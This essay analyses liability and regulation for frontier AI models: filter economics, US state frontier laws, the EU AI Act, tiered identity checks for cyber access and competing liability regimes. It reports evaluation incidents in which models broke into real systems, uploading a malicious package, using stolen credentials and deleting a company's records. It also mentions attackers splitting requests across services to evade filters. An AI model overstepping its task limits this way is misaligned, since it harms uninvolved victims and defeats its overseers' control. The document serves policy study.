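Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can help someone break into a hospital's network, and lawmakers worry that they could also help someone build a biological weapon. Some of the reasoning about intimate deepfakes applies to these harms, but much of it assumes that offenders act on impulse and that someone can afford to compensate the victims. A deepfake also harms a particular person, and the law can at least punish its maker and order platforms to delete it.

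### What carries over from deepfakes

The economic case for filters is stronger for the most capable models. The filter in the economics example costs €550,000 a month including its wrong refusals, or €6.6 million a year. If a disaster would cost €10 billion, the filter pays for itself by lowering the yearly chance of that disaster by one in 1,500. The filter could be worthwhile even if most of the attackers it blocked found help elsewhere. But someone could use the same arithmetic to justify almost any restriction by assuming a large enough disaster, and nobody has reliable estimates of the probabilities.

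By Shavell's reasoning about ability to pay, damages become a weaker deterrent, since a loss of €10 billion would bankrupt many large providers too.

Small obstacles seem to have put off many casual users of Grok, but they do much less against people with a strong motive. Suppose a filter stops 90% of attempts and an attacker rephrases a request 20 times. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the filter stops all 20 only 12% of the time. A filter that stops 99.9% of attempts would stop all 20 about 98% of the time.

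Such offenders do seem to be few. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). About two thirds had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. The count leaves out everyone Anthropic didn't catch, but it is small compared with the thousands of sexualized images people were making every hour with Grok.

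Filters also have trouble distinguishing attackers from defenders, because both ask for the same things. A hospital's security team and a blackmailer may both want to know how to exploit a flaw in the hospital's login page. In the economics example, a filter that could not distinguish lawful from unlawful requests did more harm than good. The provider of a frontier model therefore has a strong reason to find out who is asking.

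Labeling or removing outputs does little to limit harms such as cyberattacks or the release of a pathogen. Malicious code works just as well when it is labeled as AI-generated. A social network can delete a picture, but nobody can recall a pathogen or undo a data theft. Software companies can fix the flaw an attacker used, but the fix only protects against later attacks.

### When nobody meant any harm

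Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which nobody wanted the result, unlike deepfake cases, where someone wanted the picture. Anthropic was testing its models' hacking ability by having each one try to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and they broke into real systems. They were running without their usual safeguards, as is standard in such tests. An outside company, which Anthropic named in July as Irregular, provided the test environments.

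In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records.

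In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, which puts much of the blame on the test setup. By September it also blamed the models for what it called biased reasoning and recklessness, a change that matters for liability. Researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the network was real, and the model mostly kept attacking, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. This is the company's own analysis, and METR, an independent evaluation group, is investigating.

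The victims could not blame a malicious user. Hacking offenses generally require that someone intended the access, and nobody at either company appears to have intended it. A negligence claim looks more promising because someone failed to isolate the tests from the internet.

However, a negligence claim usually fails if the harm was unforeseeable. Reed and colleagues distinguish between choosing a goal, which people still do, and choosing the means, which they leave to an AI agent, a system that acts on its own to reach the goal. They cite an argument that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is transparent or explainable. Each published incident weakens that defense. A developer that repeated the same test in 2027 could hardly claim that the result was unforeseeable.

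Better isolation would not prevent every such case. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### What the frontier-model laws require

Three American states have passed laws for developers of frontier models: first California, then New York, and then Illinois, whose governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The Illinois law is the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

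California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control.

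These laws govern how a developer manages risk, not individual model outputs. If a model gives an attacker a working method of attack, that answer alone does not violate SB 53. The developer violates it by not publishing a required document, misleading the public, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. The last of these gives developers a reason to promise little. New York tries to limit vagueness by requiring developers to describe their methods "in detail", and auditors in Illinois will check whether developers keep their promises.

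The reporting duties are also narrow. California gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the four break-ins probably did not qualify. Anthropic's account mentions no deaths, injuries or losses close to $1 billion, and no attempt to deceive the company. New York uses the same definition with a 72-hour deadline, which starts when the developer learns enough to believe that an incident has occurred. The shorter deadline therefore does not help when an incident goes unnoticed, and Anthropic did not discover the earliest of its four incidents, from January 2026, until August.

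The California, New York and Illinois laws give victims no new right to damages. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under California's law, and the New York State Senate's text rules out private lawsuits over violations. Illinois's law doesn't allow them either, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. California does let employees sue if they suffer retaliation for reporting a danger, but that right doesn't cover people harmed by a model.

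California and New York preserve rights under other laws, so a victim can still bring an ordinary negligence claim. A developer's published safety framework could then be useful evidence, because one that broke its own rules would struggle to argue that it had been careful. New York also lets large developers argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) explains that providers of such models must assess and reduce systemic risks, monitor the model after release and report incidents. The Act's partial exemption for open models does not apply to them. The Act contains no right to damages, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it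 easier to sue over AI.

The EU's new product liability rules fill part of this gap, but only for individuals. If an attack shut down a hospital, an injured patient might have a claim against the model's provider under these rules, while the hospital would not.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
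| **Deadline for incident reports** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| **Annual independent audit** | No | No | From 2028 | No |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| **New right to damages for victims** | No | No | No | No |

The Illinois deadline and penalties come from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology reseller. The state penalties are small for these companies. California's maximum penalty per violation is a thousandth of the property damage that counts as catastrophic, and at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. An attorney general could find several violations at once, but publicity and the risk of a lawsuit probably matter more than the penalties.

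### Tiered access as an identity check

None of the three state laws requires developers to verify who their customers are, but some developers do so voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, sells the same underlying model under two names. Paying customers can use Claude Fable 5.2, but a less capable model usually answers when the safeguards flag a question about hacking or biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards in these fields and is for customers the company has verified.

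Sending flagged requests to a weaker model is a sensible response to rare threats. Suppose one request in 10 million comes from a dangerous attacker and a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of the others. For each attacker it catches, the filter flags about 5,000 innocent requests, but most of those users can put up with a weaker answer.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three levels of access since October:

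- **Defense Access** is for tasks such as analyzing malware and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply with a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations must also supply their business registration.
- **Red Team Access** is for people who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Only organizations can apply, for up to 75 users each, and they need evidence such as professional accreditation or certified testers.
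- **Specialized Access** is for testing systems such as power grids and flight software. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

Anthropic's checks are broader than an age check. They also cover the applicant's work, permission to test and security, and Anthropic generally keeps records of what approved users do. It forbids some activities, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, at every level. A company needs separate approval to offer the model to its own customers, and Anthropic does not yet approve products whose users can write their own instructions to the model. Without these restrictions, a verified company could give access to people nobody has checked.

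The checks can also exclude honest people. A new testing firm without a recognized accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Independent researchers can't get beyond the first level, however skilled they are. Foreign companies that want the highest level depend partly on American officials.

Identity checks also make it easier for a government to decide who may use a model. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Techzine, Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone and later restored Fable 5. With identity checks in place, it could have kept serving Americans, but that would have made the restriction easier to maintain.

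### Attackers have other suppliers

Verified access to one company's model has little effect on someone who uses a different model. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that rely on AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining freely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to commercial models through other people's accounts. One of the hacking programs, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

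This is good evidence that identity checks don't stop ordinary cybercrime, but weaker evidence that they are useless. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that made them faster and more persistent at a lower cost but gave them no new abilities. Tiered access, however, is mainly meant to withhold abilities that open models don't yet have. Attackers may have turned to open models because the checks worked, but the published findings don't show how many used open models and how many used resold access.

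The strongest models can do much more. On 1 December the NCSC reported that two models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If open models reach that level within a year, tiered access will have given defenders up to a year to find and repair flaws first. That helps only if defenders have access and use the time. Anthropic began by giving access to a small group of organizations in April and announced wider access in August, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Each expansion helps more defenders but also creates more accounts that someone could steal or resell.

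Providers can make resale harder without learning more about their customers. Anthropic requires approved organizations to replace API keys, the passwords that let software use a model, at least every seven days. From 15 December it will no longer accept long-lived keys even at the first level. A stolen key is worth less if it expires within days, but a customer who resells access can keep supplying new ones.

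Potential victims may be able to prevent many of these attacks more cheaply than anyone else, unlike the girl in the school example, who could do almost nothing to stop the deepfake. The NCSC believes that good security practice would prevent nearly all the AI-driven attacks it has seen. If so, a rule that made AI providers pay for every attack would weaken businesses' incentive to install updates. This reasoning does not extend to biological weapons, against which ordinary people have little protection.

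### Who should pay?

Suppose a security company sells an automated service that searches networks for weaknesses. It built the service on a frontier model, which it buys through a cloud company. A criminal posing as a hospital group's contractor orders a test and uses the results to lock the hospitals' patient records for ransom. The attack costs the hospitals €200 million. The criminal has €20,000 and the security company has €5 million, but the model's developer could pay the full amount.

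Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes strict liability for developers in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would treat building and releasing frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so developers would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Since no company could pay for the worst disasters, Weil would add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become much worse. Suppose the hospital attack had a 1% chance of spreading and causing €40 billion more harm than the developer could pay for. The punitive damages would be 1% of that €40 billion, or €400 million.

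This gives a developer a reason to care about disasters it could never pay for, but the amount depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the court puts the chance at 0.1%, the punitive damages fall to €40 million. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. An incident that did only €1 million of damage would therefore seldom result in punitive damages above about €9 million, however close it came to a disaster.

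Under a negligence rule with a safe harbor, the developer pays only if it was careless, and meeting an approved standard rules out liability. Developers know in advance what they must do, and careful ones have less reason to refuse lawful requests. An Illinois-style audit could serve as the test, though the current state laws don't offer this protection. However, a developer could meet the standard and still release a dangerous model. Anthropic found that its own checks before release had not revealed how badly its models could behave in the four break-ins. A safe harbor based on such checks would have protected the company from liability for the harm they missed.

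Joint and several liability, which Nguyen and colleagues favor for careless companies and users, helps the hospitals most when at least one wrongdoer is rich. Suppose a court assigns 70% of the fault to the criminal, 25% to the security company and 5% to the developer. If each pays only its own share, the hospitals collect €10 million from the developer and everything the other two own, about €15 million in total. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the whole €200 million from the developer. But the developer may respond by refusing to supply small security companies. Lawmakers could limit this by making a defendant jointly liable only if its share of the fault exceeds a set minimum.

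Compulsory insurance can compensate victims when the wrongdoer lacks the money. American nuclear plants show how it might work for very large losses. Each operator must carry $500 million of insurance, and if an accident causes more damage than that, all the operators contribute to a common pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. This gives operators a reason to watch each other's safety. However, insurers usually set premiums from past losses, and no frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe, so the premium might be little more than a guess. One flaw in a popular model could also lead to claims from thousands of customers at once, and a capped pool would leave victims uncompensated for losses above the cap.

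Others would make the user mainly responsible. The United States has taken this approach to guns since 2005, when Congress protected manufacturers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. The approach has moral appeal, because the criminal chose to attack the hospitals, and it leaves developers free to supply useful tools. In this case, however, the hospitals would recover €20,000. Prison is a real threat to a criminal the police can find, but hardly to one who works for a hostile government. And if no user did anything wrong, as in Anthropic's tests, victims would have nobody to sue.

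### One attack, four duties

The proposals mostly concern who pays afterwards. Lawmakers can also give each party the precaution it is best placed to take. Teichmann suggests dividing duties by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability, and Reed and colleagues use similar criteria. For the hospital attack, such a division might look like this:

| Party | Duty | What it should do here | What would count as a failure |
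|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Testing | Measure how well the model can break into networks, add safeguards and warn customers of its limits | Releasing it untested or ignoring bad results |
| **Cloud company that sells access** | Access checks | Confirm that the security company is genuine and qualified | Selling to anyone with a payment card |
| **Security company (deployer)** | Context | Ask the hospitals directly whether they ordered the test | Accepting the criminal's word |
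| **Criminal (user)** | Honest intent | Attack only systems whose owner has agreed | Lying about permission |

Under the table's division of duties, the criminal is guilty, and the security company was careless because a phone call to the hospitals would have exposed the lie. The developer and the cloud company owe nothing if they met their duties. This is fair to them, but the hospitals can then recover only about €5 million. Although each company's duties are clear, the hospitals still bear most of the loss unless the security company has to carry insurance that matches the risk.

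The answer is less clear if every company took reasonable care. The criminal might bribe a hospital manager to confirm the test. Or he might split the attack into harmless-looking questions and send them to several services, so that no provider sees the whole plan. Stricter checks would catch some of these attempts but also delay thousands of legitimate tests.

The parties may also lack the information they need. Reed and colleagues point out that companies often keep knowledge of risks to themselves for commercial reasons, and that some risks arise only when several companies' products interact. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. A security company would need to know this before letting such a model work unsupervised. Anthropic published the figures, but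 another developer might not. EU law at least requires developers to tell businesses that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limits.

Two of the four rows can disappear with an open-weight model, because a criminal can download it and remove its safeguards without anyone selling him access or any deployer asking about permission. The developer can still test the model before publishing the weights, and this may be the last useful precaution any company can take. A reseller of stolen access belongs in the second row but does not intend to check anyone.

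The table also leaves out the hospitals. If they had ignored a security update for a year, a court might reduce the damages they could recover. That would encourage better security, but patients whose treatment was delayed had no control over the update and should not lose compensation because of it.

The four break-ins by Anthropic's models fit the table worst, because the testing required by the first row caused the harm and there was no dishonest user for the last row to cover. Strict liability is easiest to defend here. The developer set the task and ran the models without their usual safeguards, while the companies they broke into had no part in the test. The developer would not be paying for a criminal's choice. If its testing partner caused the misconfiguration, the two companies can divide the cost by contract, which the victims never had a chance to do.
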